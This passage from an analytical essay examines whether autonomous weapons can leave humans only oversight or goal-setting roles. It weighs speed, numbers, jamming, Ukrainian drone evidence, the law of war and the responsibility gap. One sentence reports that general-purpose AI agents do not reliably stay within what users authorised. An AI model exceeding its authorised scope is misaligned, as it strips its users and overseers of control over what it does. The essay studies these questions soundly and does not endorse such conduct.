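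The lieutenant may also find that the enemy crews have abandoned their vehicles and that children are climbing on one of them. He can hold fire even if nobody warned him about children on air-defence vehicles, whereas a munition can do so only if someone anticipated the situation, wrote a rule for it and fitted a sensor that can detect it. Afterwards, the lieutenant can explain what he did, and a court can punish him. Engineers can correct a munition's software or withdraw the munition from service, but only people can be held responsible for what it did.

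Heins fairly answers some of this by noting that soldiers also behave unexpectedly, and that armies accept the risk and take corrective action. Machines with the same software would perform equally well, and engineers could improve them all at once. But they would also all make the same mistakes, so a hundred identical munitions might misjudge a hazy road in the same way, which a hundred lieutenants probably would not do.

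Michael also recommends mission command for autonomous weapons and bases the case on trust, which grows with time, shared experience and demonstrated competence. But he notes that people are more likely to grasp a commander's guidance when it isn't "easily programmable". A weapon without close human oversight would therefore need mission orders, the commander's intent and the law of war in its software, as well as the logic to judge whether an attack is legal. That is far harder than recognising a vehicle, and in the American working paper people choose suitable places and signatures so that the weapon doesn't have to do it.

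Devitt more accurately says that orders for people leave room for interpretation so that they can "get the job done", while orders for machines have to spell out many more options and authorise a response to each. One reason for caution about such detailed orders is the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led the British to disaster. Devitt contrasts that plan with the mission orders they might have used instead. An officer who fills in the seven settings is much closer to writing a detailed plan than to practising mission command.

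### Narrow and broad orders

An order such as "deny this area to the enemy" would be better described as mission command. The officer chooses a goal and a place, and the machine works out the rest. It might attack armoured vehicles, fuel lorries or anyone carrying a weapon, or destroy a bridge that the enemy needs but that may also be the villagers' only way to a hospital. The officer has still set parameters, but these no longer determine what the weapon may attack.

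A commander can test whether an order is narrow by showing it to two officers, along with a photograph of a vehicle and its surroundings, and asking each separately whether the weapon may attack. If the order specifies one model of tracked vehicle, a bounded area, a period and the conditions for holding fire, the officers should nearly always agree. If the order is only to deny the area, they may disagree about a fuel lorry, a lone motorcyclist or a tractor towing a trailer under a tarpaulin, and no person will have decided those cases before the software does.

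A sound order must be clear enough to apply without guesswork and must pick out things that an army may lawfully attack. A narrow order can meet the first requirement and fail the second. Two officers would easily agree on whether three vehicles are present, but the count is little help in telling whether they belong to the enemy. A radar's signal meets both requirements fairly well. Deveraux suggests that a weapon could find a command post by looking for tents with heavy radio emissions, but this is less reliable because a relief agency's camp might fit the same description.

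Deveraux's aerial minefield shows how staff can turn a broad goal into narrow limits. The commander wants to deny terrain, and the planners translate that aim into boundaries and vehicle types before anything takes off, so the machine never has to interpret the word "deny".

Software that turns spoken or written orders into plans could take over this translation. Devitt suggests that a commander might prompt an AI system with a type of task, an objective such as securing a building, the relevant areas, the lawful targets and protected objects, and constraints such as no harm to civilians. As an early sign of what this might be like, Devitt cites a magazine designer who gave an image generator hundreds of phrases before it produced a suitable picture of an astronaut. The designer could discard the failed images, but an officer cannot test the wording of a prompt by launching munitions.

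The timing of the translation therefore matters. If software turns "clear the valley for our aircraft by four" into the seven settings, and an officer checks and corrects them before launch, the munition still receives a narrow order. But automation bias may lead an officer in a hurry to accept a neat list and miss that the box now includes the village. Comparing the list with the original order, line by line and on a map, would be a useful safeguard.

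Software that keeps interpreting a commander's order during the mission can revise the targets and methods when nobody is there to check. It might cope better with changes the planners did not foresee, which is the attraction of mission command. But in 2026 leading developers disclosed that general-purpose AI agents do not reliably stay within what their users have authorised. An army that wants such software to plan its missions could still set the area, time limit and number of attacks in a separate, simpler program that the planning software cannot change.

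## The argument that people must step back, premise by premise

A veto may come too late, and limits that an officer sets at 2 p.m. may be wrong by 3. People who think the reduced roles are unavoidable often accept this, but reply that armies will have no alternative. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Combat will become too fast for human decisions.
2. There will be too many machines for people to direct one by one.
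3. Jamming will cut the links between people and machines.
4. The machines will perform well enough alone.
5. A side that keeps people in the loop will lose to a side that does not.

So people will, or must, end up with oversight or goal-setting only.

Heins makes nearly all of this argument in his 2018 paper. He expects computers to process more information than people, faster and more accurately. A thousand small drones, costing about $1.5 million in total, could overwhelm a base's defences. An enemy could also jam or hack a control link. If an adversary automated killing to gain speed, he writes, the United States would have "no choice" but to do the same.

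Speed, numbers or jamming could each make it impractical for people to approve every strike. But the argument also requires that machines can do the job in the same missions where people can't. If machines work best against warships in open water and jamming is worst over towns, people could still decide at sea, and machines would be a poor substitute over towns. The argument also depends on the premise that the attack must go ahead, but an army that can neither communicate with a munition nor trust it can decide not to launch it.

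The premises also support different human roles. Jamming prevents people from vetoing attacks as well as approving them, so people can only set goals. Large numbers still allow oversight, as long as few attacks start at once.

### Speed

Time pressure is severe in missile defence, where an operator facing ten missiles may have 2.5 seconds for each. Heins cites a 2014 Pentagon assessment that identified four parts of the American missile-defence system as "autonomous combat systems", designed to respond faster than an operator could.

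Long-range strikes are very different. The best public account of Ukraine's is CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank paper based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with arms companies. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that attacks Russian oil refineries, usually receives a 15-to-20-page, minute-by-minute mission plan. Such drones' routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, and one target was over 1,250 kilometres away. At 150 kilometres per hour, that flight would take more than eight hours. A ten-minute review of the target before launch would add about 2 per cent to the total time.

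Moving vehicles fall between these cases. A pilot who steers a drone by video may see the picture two or three seconds late, and in that time a lorry travelling at 64 kilometres per hour covers 36 to 53 metres. The pilot may well be too slow to steer the drone into the lorry, but may still have plenty of time to recognise it as military and choose to attack it, and can then let software do the steering.

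Supporters of autonomy also argue more generally that the side with the shorter OODA loop wins. But removing a human decision saves only the time that decision takes. In the 2003 Baghdad strike, about 48 minutes passed between the supposed sighting of Saddam Hussein and the bomber's change of course. Suppose final approval took five of those minutes. Removing it would have saved five minutes, while halving the time for everything else would have saved more than 20. Software that finds and identifies targets faster can give an army most of the gain in speed while keeping human approval.

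### Numbers

Ukrainian forces recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, or about 2,250 a day, according to DroneXL (2026). If a person took five minutes to approve each strike, the approvals would take 187 hours a day, which 24 people could cover in eight-hour shifts. More people would be needed in practice because strikes bunch together and units work separately, but even 20 times as many would be fewer than 500.

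People almost certainly chose the targets in the great majority of those strikes, but flying takes far more of their time. Most of Ukraine's attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video feed, and one pilot can steer only one at a time. CSIS reports that pilots often needed eight or nine drones per target without autonomous navigation, but one or two with it. Large numbers are therefore a good reason to automate flying, but a weaker one to automate the choice of target.

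If hundreds of drones arrive together, a person might approve targets in groups rather than one at a time. Approving forty vehicles individually, at 30 seconds each, would take 20 minutes. If the vehicles were driving in eight columns of five and each column took a minute, the same person could finish in eight minutes. The directive already allows operators of semi-autonomous weapons to select a specific group of targets.

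Group approval works as long as the vehicles stay together and the operator can see all of them. But one wrong decision destroys five vehicles, and the operator is more likely to miss an ambulance in the middle of a column. If the columns scatter before the drones arrive, the drones need new approval. If they attack without it, the operator has in effect only set parameters.

Today's swarms are mostly too small to test this argument. The Decoder, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes Ukrainian missions with one reconnaissance drone and two that carry explosives. An operator marks the area to attack, and the drones coordinate which will strike and when. Three drones are unlikely to overload an operator. Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200, but nobody has independently verified the claim, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target,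 and killed three in Ukraine*. The software in that demonstration reportedly let drones plan their own flight paths when jammed, which is much easier than distinguishing a soldier from a farmer.

Heins relies on an attack by 13 drones on two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. The Russians stopped the attack, but three drones exploded when they hit the ground. He calculates that 1,300 drones would have produced 300 explosions, which he calls a highly successful attack by almost any measure. But a drone that explodes where it falls has not necessarily hit anything. The example mainly supports automatic defences, because 1,300 drones would have overwhelmed the Russians, while the attackers could have chosen their targets the day before.

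### Jamming and terminal guidance

The premise about jamming has the most evidence. Along the front in Ukraine, both armies jam radio so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. The armies most commonly respond by using terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight after a person has chosen the target.

CSIS describes how this works with the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. The pilot flies the drone to the area by video, with an enlarged picture in one corner for identifying targets. If jamming disrupts the connection on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is past the jamming. Once the pilot has confirmed a target by eye and locked on to it, the drone makes the final approach by itself. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for instance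 to steer towards a tank's thinner armour.

This defeats some jamming because the pilot can choose a target before the drone enters the jammed zone. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, while target-recognition software in combat locks on from about a kilometre away on average. In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone lost its link after an operator had selected the target, but it still struck what was probably a Russian tank, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026).

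Published hit rates suggest a large improvement:

| Who supplied the figure | Without terminal guidance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian military and company interviewees | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Front-line operators, on cheap FPV drones | 10–15%, or 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No figure |
| The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules | No figure | Two to five times higher |

The first two rows come from CSIS and the third from Hindustan Times. None is the result of a controlled trial, and the companies have products to sell. For a highly skilled pilot, the improvement would be closer to a doubling than to the fivefold jump in the first row. A hit also means landing within a "reasonable radius", which may not destroy the target. Still, a Russian source seems to agree that AI guidance helps. A Telegram channel that analyses captured drones credited the Hornet, an American-made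 munition with AI guidance, with a success rate above 80 per cent, as Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports.

Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that the technique spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range ones in 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The number of strikes depends on how many such drones Ukraine uses as well as how often they hit.

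All these numbers measure how well software reaches a target that a person has chosen. They strongly support automating the last kilometre, but they do not show how well software would choose a target.

### Other ways around a broken link

An army can also replace the radio with a cable. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. The drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies, and because the signals travel through glass, the enemy can't jam them. Without a radio link, the drone also doesn't reveal where its operator is, and the operator can still watch and steer until impact. But the drone can't fly farther than its cable, and the spool uses up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries. Russia has also used mesh networks, in which drones pass on one another's signals.

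| Method | Who chooses the target | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | The operator, who can change it until impact | Within the length of the cable |
| Terminal guidance | The operator, before the link fails | Where the link lasts until the target is in view |
| Planned route to a fixed target | Planners, before launch | Against things that stay put, such as refineries |
| Search for a type of target | Software, within preset limits | Also against moving targets beyond any link |

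Even total jamming does not force people to give up choosing fixed targets, because a drone's software can still guide it to the place they picked. Ukraine's long-range drones can navigate without satellites by comparing roads and rivers with stored images, then switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, according to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

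The jamming premise is strongest for moving targets far behind the front, which is where the Hornet operates. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting (*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The munition's software can detect, track and engage targets, but "AI targeting" might mean that the software found a lorry for a person to choose, or that it chose the lorry itself. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, calls the Hornet's homing semi-autonomous. A Russian security source quoted by the state agency Tass said that most of Ukraine's drones followed programmed routes, but that some aimed at high-value targets were still under active control. If that is right, Ukraine has kept people most involved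 in the strikes where a mistake would waste the most.

### How far machines have chosen targets

Three cases from Ukraine go further than terminal guidance, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

Russia's V2U drone has a small computer that can run target-selection software. Salon reports that examples Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer contained the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator was controlling them. This is good evidence that nobody could have intervened in flight, but weaker evidence that the drones selected their own targets, because a drone without a radio could also be flying to a target that someone fixed before launch.

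The second case relies largely on the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He claimed that around mid-2024 ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their links near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Ukraine has not confirmed this and officially says it does not field such weapons, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). In Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy says human-piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". If his account is true, ten drones hit perhaps three targets, and the inspection could not show what the software had detected when it attacked.

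The best-documented case is the strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three. Investigators recovered an unencrypted computer and could read the code that specified what the drone had been trained to attack. They think the drone was aiming for the station's propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation that Hindustan Times summarises.

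How much the machine decided is debatable. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses the strongest label, and Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Salon considers the drone's autonomy less comprehensive than the V2U's because people had picked the petrol station and the software only chose the final aim point. If the station was the target, the drone resembled a guided missile with a sophisticated seeker. If it was only the area to search, the operators had set parameters and left the choice of target to the drone. Either way, nobody could call off the attack when people gathered nearby.

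These cases show that machine selection of targets has probably moved from prototypes into combat, but not that it has become normal. No reliable counts exist, but reports suggest that drones with any AI targeting, navigation or homing are a small percentage of the millions both sides have used. Drones that choose their own targets must be an even smaller share.

### Performance in tests and against an enemy who adapts

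In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry held what it called the first large-scale test of automatic guidance with a single scenario and clear criteria. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass. Six of seven manufacturers passed, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*.

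This is real progress, because Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* had earlier reported that such drones could not reliably hit moving targets. But three attempts are too few to establish a drone's hit rate. A drone with a 50 per cent hit rate would pass half the time, and one with a 70 per cent hit rate would pass 78 per cent of the time. Seven drones with a 70 per cent hit rate would average five or six passes, so the result fits the figures CSIS collected.

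The test also left out target selection, the harder half of the job, since everyone knew that the vehicle on the range was the target. To test selection, the ministry would need civilian lorries, damaged tanks, surrendering crews and decoys, and would have to count wrong attacks as well as hits. To be 95 per cent confident that software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target less than once in 1,000 encounters, testers would need about 3,000 varied encounters without a mistake.

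Even 3,000 encounters would reveal little about situations that nobody thought to include, and an enemy will look for those. If Russian crews discover that a certain net over a lorry fools the software, they will cover every lorry with it, and an error that was rare on the range will become common at the front. CSIS reports that target-recognition software needs continuous updates from the battlefield for this reason. But after each update, the army is using a different version from the one it tested. Testers can rerun the old cases in simulation, but those won't include the enemy's latest trick.

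People have weaknesses too. They get tired, and according to CSIS, software can sometimes detect camouflaged targets that the human eye misses. A fair test would compare a person alone, software alone, and a person choosing targets with the software's help. The Ukrainian figures compare steering by hand with steering by software, so they do not show which of the three selects targets best.

Several specialists doubt that software can yet work without an operator. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones still generally needed a person to identify targets or to retrain the software for new surroundings. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 Ukrainian news report, was open to drones that search an area after losing contact. But he warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make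 an error that endangered friendly troops or civilians, and he expected operators to remain necessary in the medium term. These judgements may become outdated quickly, as the judgement about moving targets did.

### The pressure from rivals

Competition could make armies hand decisions to machines even when they would rather not. Small Wars Journal argues that the first state to make fully autonomous strikes normal will change what others expect, and that commanders may see removing people as a practical necessity before any formal policy allows it. A software update can spread a new capability across many units much faster than an army can rewrite its rules. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted that by 2027 people would be fully or partly removed from decisions to engage targets.

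Heins supports this view with the example of the machine gun. In 1893, he recounts, about 300 colonial police with five machine guns killed some 2,000 Matabele attackers in what is now Zimbabwe and lost five men. European armies did not take the lesson seriously enough before the First World War. But people aimed and fired those guns, so the example shows the danger of rejecting a new weapon and is weak evidence about who should choose its targets. Ukraine has also adopted AI guidance while officially leaving the decision to strike to people. Moreover, only one side had machine guns in 1893. Once both sides in Europe had them, neither gained a lasting advantage and both suffered terribly, which is arguably a reason for rivals to agree on limits.

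Whether an army gains by removing human approval depends on how much faster it becomes and how many more mistakes it makes. Suppose an army that requires human approval for every strike carries out 100 strikes in a day.

| | Attacks | Share on the right target | Right targets hit | Wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With approval | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Without approval, 20% more attacks | 120 | 70% | 84 | 36 |
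| Without approval, twice as many attacks | 200 | 70% | 140 | 60 |

In the second row, the army gives up human approval and hits fewer real targets than before. In the third, it gains a large military advantage and makes six times as many mistakes. So the rivalry premise can be true in some battles, but only where approval was limiting the army and the software is good enough. These figures are invented. No public data from Ukraine compare forces that differ only in whether a person chooses the targets.

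Mistakes can also harm the army that makes them. It will sometimes hit its own troops or waste expensive munitions on decoys. Mistakes can also lead commanders to restrict a weapon's use. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Air Force barred crews from firing without its authorisation. An unreliable weapon may therefore achieve less than a slower one that commanders trust.

States can also agree to restrain themselves, as they did in 1995 when they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, even though such lasers would have had military uses. Limits on autonomy are harder to police because, as Hindustan Times points out, a drone that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that only homes in on a target a person chose. Inspectors might have to examine software recovered from the wreckage to tell the two apart, and in future cases that software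 may be encrypted. Small Wars Journal therefore favors shared standards for testing and accountability over a total ban, which adversaries could evade. States might also agree on limits that outsiders can observe more easily, such as keeping certain weapons out of a border zone.

### Machines that react to each other

Competition can also create the speed that supposedly makes human decisions impossible. If one side's weapons attack without waiting for approval, the other side has less time to respond and may automate its defences, which leaves the first side with less time too. Each step can make sense to the army taking it, but both sides lose the chance to find out whether an incident was an accident. CNAS (2021) warned that people might lose control over escalation and find it harder to end a war, even if competition had made delegation seem necessary.

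RAND, an American research organisation, explored this danger in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), using a wargame about a conventional conflict between forces that had AI and autonomous systems. Players chose how autonomous their systems would be and used those settings to signal resolve and commitment to the other side, so a choice about the human role also became a threat. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The researchers also concluded that crewed systems might deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's signals that it wants to de-escalate.

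RAND called the study exploratory and recommended wargaming more scenarios. One game can show how such an accident might happen, but not how often it would happen or whether slower forces under human control would have escalated anyway. The machines were also imaginary and behaved as the game's organizers assumed they would. Real software might be more cautious, or fail in ways that nobody involved anticipated.

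The game does suggest a practical difference between automatic defense and automatic counterattack. An automatic gun that shoots down missiles near its own ship can do relatively little to widen a war, although it can still hit an airliner or a friendly aircraft. A weapon that automatically attacks the launcher may strike another country's territory, so it can turn a single unexplained shot into an exchange of fire. A state could allow the automatic gun but require a person to decide whether to attack the launcher. The need for speed would be a weak objection to this rule if the launcher was going to stay in place for the next hour.

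### From some tasks to all, and from "will" to "should"

The argument is convincing for intercepting a salvo of missiles and for steering a drone through its last few hundred metres. It has some force for hunting moving vehicles beyond the reach of any link, if the software can recognise them reliably and few civilians are around. These cases don't establish that people will end up with a reduced role in general. The same military may have an operator at sea who can't approve each interceptor and planners who spend days planning a strike on a refinery. To show that one reduced role will become normal for both, the argument's supporters would need evidence that time, numbers or jamming rule out human approval in most missions, and that machines perform well enough in those missions.

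Those who argue that people must step back would also need to show separately that this would be good. "Must" often means only "must, to win", and an army may have other obligations, such as protecting civilians, that forbid some ways of winning. A prediction can also help bring about what it describes. Bächle and Bareis argue in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that visions of these weapons already provoke investment, competition and policy, even though fully autonomous weapons beyond human control remain largely a conceptual possibility. A government that believes its rivals will inevitably remove human control may buy weapons that give those rivals a reason to do so.

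Heins says that autonomous weapons seem inevitable and that American commanders must prepare to use them. But he also recommends that the United States support an international ban on offensive ones, because even an imperfect ban might reduce the death and destruction these weapons cause.

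## Responsibility and the law of war when nobody approves each attack

An army that cannot approve each strike in time must still obey the law of war. That law sets out what attackers must judge and do, though it does not mention loops or levels of autonomy. For either reduced human role, we can therefore ask who does these things and when.

### Three duties

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty, but most of its rules on attacks also bind non-members as customary law, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a legal defence of autonomous weapons by two professors at the US Naval War College.

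*Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at military targets, not at civilians or civilian objects. They must also direct each weapon at a specific target. For example, if a weapon has sensors that can tell military from civilian aircraft, it would be unlawful to launch it with those sensors off where airliners might be flying. When attackers are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must assume that the person is, although Schmitt and Thurnher say that this applies only to doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate.

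*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. There is no formula for "excessive". An attack is judged by what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand. If a commander reasonably expects an attack to kill five civilians and it kills 15, the attack was still proportionate as long as five deaths would not have been excessive. The advantage also depends on the situation at the time. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops gives a greater military advantage than destroying the same tank far from the front.

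*Precautions* include doing everything feasible to check that the target is military and choosing the weapons and tactics that endanger civilians least. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

| Duty | Oversight only | Mission parameters only |
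|---|---|---|
| Telling targets from civilians | The software, in each attack; the overseer can correct it before impact | The officer, who chooses a target type and area before launch; then the software |
| Weighing harm against advantage | The commander who puts the weapon into action; then the overseer, if there is time | The officer, once, for every attack in the mission |
| Calling off an attack | The overseer, while the link works | Nobody after launch, though the software can hold fire under the officer's rules |

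An overseer with four seconds to decide may recognise a bus but can hardly weigh its passengers' lives against the value of destroying an air-defence vehicle. In practice, someone has to make that judgment earlier and give the overseer a simple instruction, such as to abort whenever a bus is near the target. Both reduced roles therefore depend heavily on judgments that people make before the weapon finds a target.

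The duty to choose the least harmful means limits both roles. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that an army may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm, is readily available, would work as well and would not put its operator at significant risk. So the law may require the army to have a person approve the strike if the link to the munition over the valley works, the munition can safely circle for another minute, and approval would make mistakes less likely.

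It would not always do so. In 1994, American F-15 pilots flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them by sight, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. If software would make fewer such mistakes, the same duty could favour using it.

States must also review whether a new weapon is lawful, but the review covers its intended use in general and cannot determine whether an officer may launch it at a particular place and time.

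### The case for judging beforehand

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that machines will not soon be able to make the judgments the law requires, but argue that they don't have to, because people can make these judgments when they program the weapon and when they decide to launch it. The decisive moment is when a commander sends the weapon into a particular place, knowing its physical limits and the values programmed into it.

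They explain how this could work for proportionality. Software could estimate how many civilians a strike would harm from the weapon's blast, the type of building and the likely number of people inside, much as American staff already do. A person would set the maximum acceptable harm for each kind of target in advance. They think a limit of one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If even one death would be too many, the commander would lower the limit or, if the weapon did not allow this, not launch it.

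More advanced software might adjust the limit on its own, for example by allowing more harm when it finds a group of tanks than when it finds only one. This is a much bigger step than the fixed limit, because the officer would have approved a rule for calculating acceptable deaths without knowing what number it would produce.

The law does not demand perfection from people or machines. Schmitt and Thurnher compare the preset limits to rules of engagement, which can be stricter than the law. Their case is strongest for a short mission in a place with few civilians. They admit that a commander's decision generally becomes less reasonable as more time passes since anyone last programmed the weapon. An officer may have studied the daily movements of people in an area, but those movements change.

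Critics of autonomous weapons make the same point more strongly. In their 2019 report *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that the conditions that justified launching a loitering weapon may change quickly, especially when the enemy is trying to surprise its opponent. The state still owes civilians a duty of care, but its soldiers can no longer influence what happens. They wrote the report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on autonomous weapons.

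### A school bus at three o'clock

Suppose the officer launches the three munitions at 2 p.m. with the settings described earlier. At 3 p.m. a bus carrying 30 schoolchildren enters the search area. If the bus drives through and the software correctly identifies it as a wheeled vehicle, the munitions ignore it.

If the bus stops 60 metres from an air-defence vehicle, the officer's rule against attacking with other vehicles within 100 metres should make the munition hold fire. By setting that rule an hour earlier, the officer has in effect already carried out the duty to cancel the attack. The rule might work better than a tired overseer, as long as the camera detects the bus.

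Suppose the bus is parked under trees, where the camera misses it, but a soldier on a nearby hill sees it and radios headquarters. An overseer with a working link could abort the attack, but in the strict mission-parameter role nobody could, even though headquarters knew about the children. If the munitions needed a continuing signal from headquarters, someone could switch the signal off, but with the ten-minute setting the munitions might still attack before 3:10.

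Schmitt and Thurnher would judge the officer by what was reasonable at 2 p.m. A bus at 3 p.m. is to be expected on a school day. An officer who never asked about the school run probably failed to take feasible precautions, since the mission could have ended at 2:45. But if the bus was evacuating children from a village that had unexpectedly come under fire, the launch might have been lawful even if a munition killed them.

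That result is harsh, but the same reasoning applies to artillery. With the munition, though, the judgment has to last longer. A shell usually lands within a minute or two of the last human decision, while the munition may strike two hours after it. Some older weapons could also fly for hours. The American AGM-129A cruise missile had a range of up to 2,000 miles, or nearly four hours at the speed of an airliner. But a cruise missile normally flies to a place that someone has picked, whereas the munition could attack anywhere in 20 square kilometres.

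The expected advantage can go out of date too. If the air force cancels the four o'clock flight while the munitions are searching, destroying the air-defence vehicles is worth much less. The officer may have accepted a risk to one civilian per vehicle at launch, but perhaps no civilian death would be acceptable now. The software could still apply the old limit, even if it correctly counts the people near a vehicle.

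If there is a 10 per cent chance of a change that would alter the judgment in each half-hour, the chance of such a change is 19 per cent over one hour and 34 per cent over two. The officer could instead send the munitions one after another, for 40 minutes each, and reconsider before each launch. The chance of such a change during any one flight would then be about 13 per cent, but only one munition would be over the valley at a time.

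Launching a weapon may be unreasonable if the officer knows that nobody will be able to recall it, even if the same launch would be reasonable with a working recall signal. An army might argue that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that jamming made it impossible to cancel the attack. That may excuse the officer's failure to cancel the attack, but not necessarily the earlier decision to launch.

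### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would be wrong to use because nobody could fairly be blamed for the deaths they caused. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. A truly autonomous weapon makes choices that its designers and users neither control nor can fully predict.
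3. It would be unfair to blame the designers for those choices, especially if they had warned of the risk.
4. It would be unfair to blame the commander, whose orders did not determine what the weapon chose.
5. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.

So nobody is responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a court might convict nobody after a wrong attack. To convict someone of a war crime, the court must find a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. The commander, engineers and reviewers might each point to their limited part in the attack and to the weapon's unpredictability.

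Schmitt and Thurnher reply that a person always programs the weapon and decides to launch it. If an operator sends a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants into an area where they mix, the operator commits the war crime of an indiscriminate attack. Superiors who ordered this, or knew about it and did nothing, are also criminally responsible.

This is convincing when someone has behaved badly. The case is harder when everyone acted reasonably but the munition mistook a tractor for a target in a kind of haze no test had covered. There may be no criminal then, but the same is true when a carefully aimed shell has a hidden defect. If the lack of a culprit after an accident were enough to make a weapon wrong, armies would have to give up most of their weapons.

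Sparrow's second premise matters most. It fits a machine that learns during the mission and forms its own plans much better than a munition that searches a small area for one model of vehicle. The fourth premise is also open to doubt. A commander who knowingly launches an unpredictable weapon has chosen to risk other people's lives, and can fairly be blamed for that even without choosing the victim.

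In 2016, Heather Roff wrote a briefing paper for United Nations talks, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, with Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. The paper mentions a precedent from navies that use trained marine mammals to find mines and divers, where a handler may be accountable for failing to train or care for an animal properly. By analogy, a commander could be held responsible for neglecting an autonomous weapon without having intended what it did.

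Roff and Moyes also suggest developing the law on recklessness, dereliction of duty and strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. They say that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness in combat, but Amoroso and Tamburrini list recklessness among the mental states that can support a conviction. Until lawyers settle this disagreement, the size of the gap in criminal responsibility remains unclear. States could narrow the gap through their own military law.

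### Wood's answer: extending the will or handing it over

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people can keep both control and responsibility even when nobody can intervene after launch. He mainly distinguishes between systems that extend a person's will and systems to which a person delegates the act of willing.

Suppose a soldier sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square. Each attack follows from what the soldier wanted. If the weapon sometimes confuses tanks with bulldozers, the soldier might send it only at night, when builders are unlikely to be working. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says the soldier was still in control and is responsible for taking the risk. He compares this to throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might also be inside.

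By contrast, an officer who approves whatever target a computer recommends may have handed the decision to it while formally making it. Wood's main example is AI decision-support systems, although he accepts that good design and training can help people use them to make better judgments. On this view, an officer who sets careful limits and then loses contact with the weapon can have more control than one who approves every strike out of habit.

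An odd consequence of this view, which Wood accepts, is that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is merely using it with gross negligence. So the fact that a weapon is "controlled" in this sense is very little evidence that civilians are safe from it. His argument gives much stronger grounds for holding someone responsible for an attack than for judging the attack acceptable, and he does not claim that control alone makes an attack permissible.

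Wood does add conditions. Users must understand the weapon well enough to foresee reasonably what it will do, and responsible use requires narrow limits on place and time. He excludes weapons that go on learning in the field, and he assumes that armies are trying in good faith to obey the law. Four orders show where broader parameters stop meeting these conditions:

| Order | Does the weapon extend the officer's will? |
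|---|---|
| Attack one model of air-defence vehicle in a 20-square-kilometre box for two hours | Yes, if the officer knows when the software fails |
| Attack any group of three or more vehicles on a supply road | Yes, but the officer has knowingly put aid convoys and families at risk |
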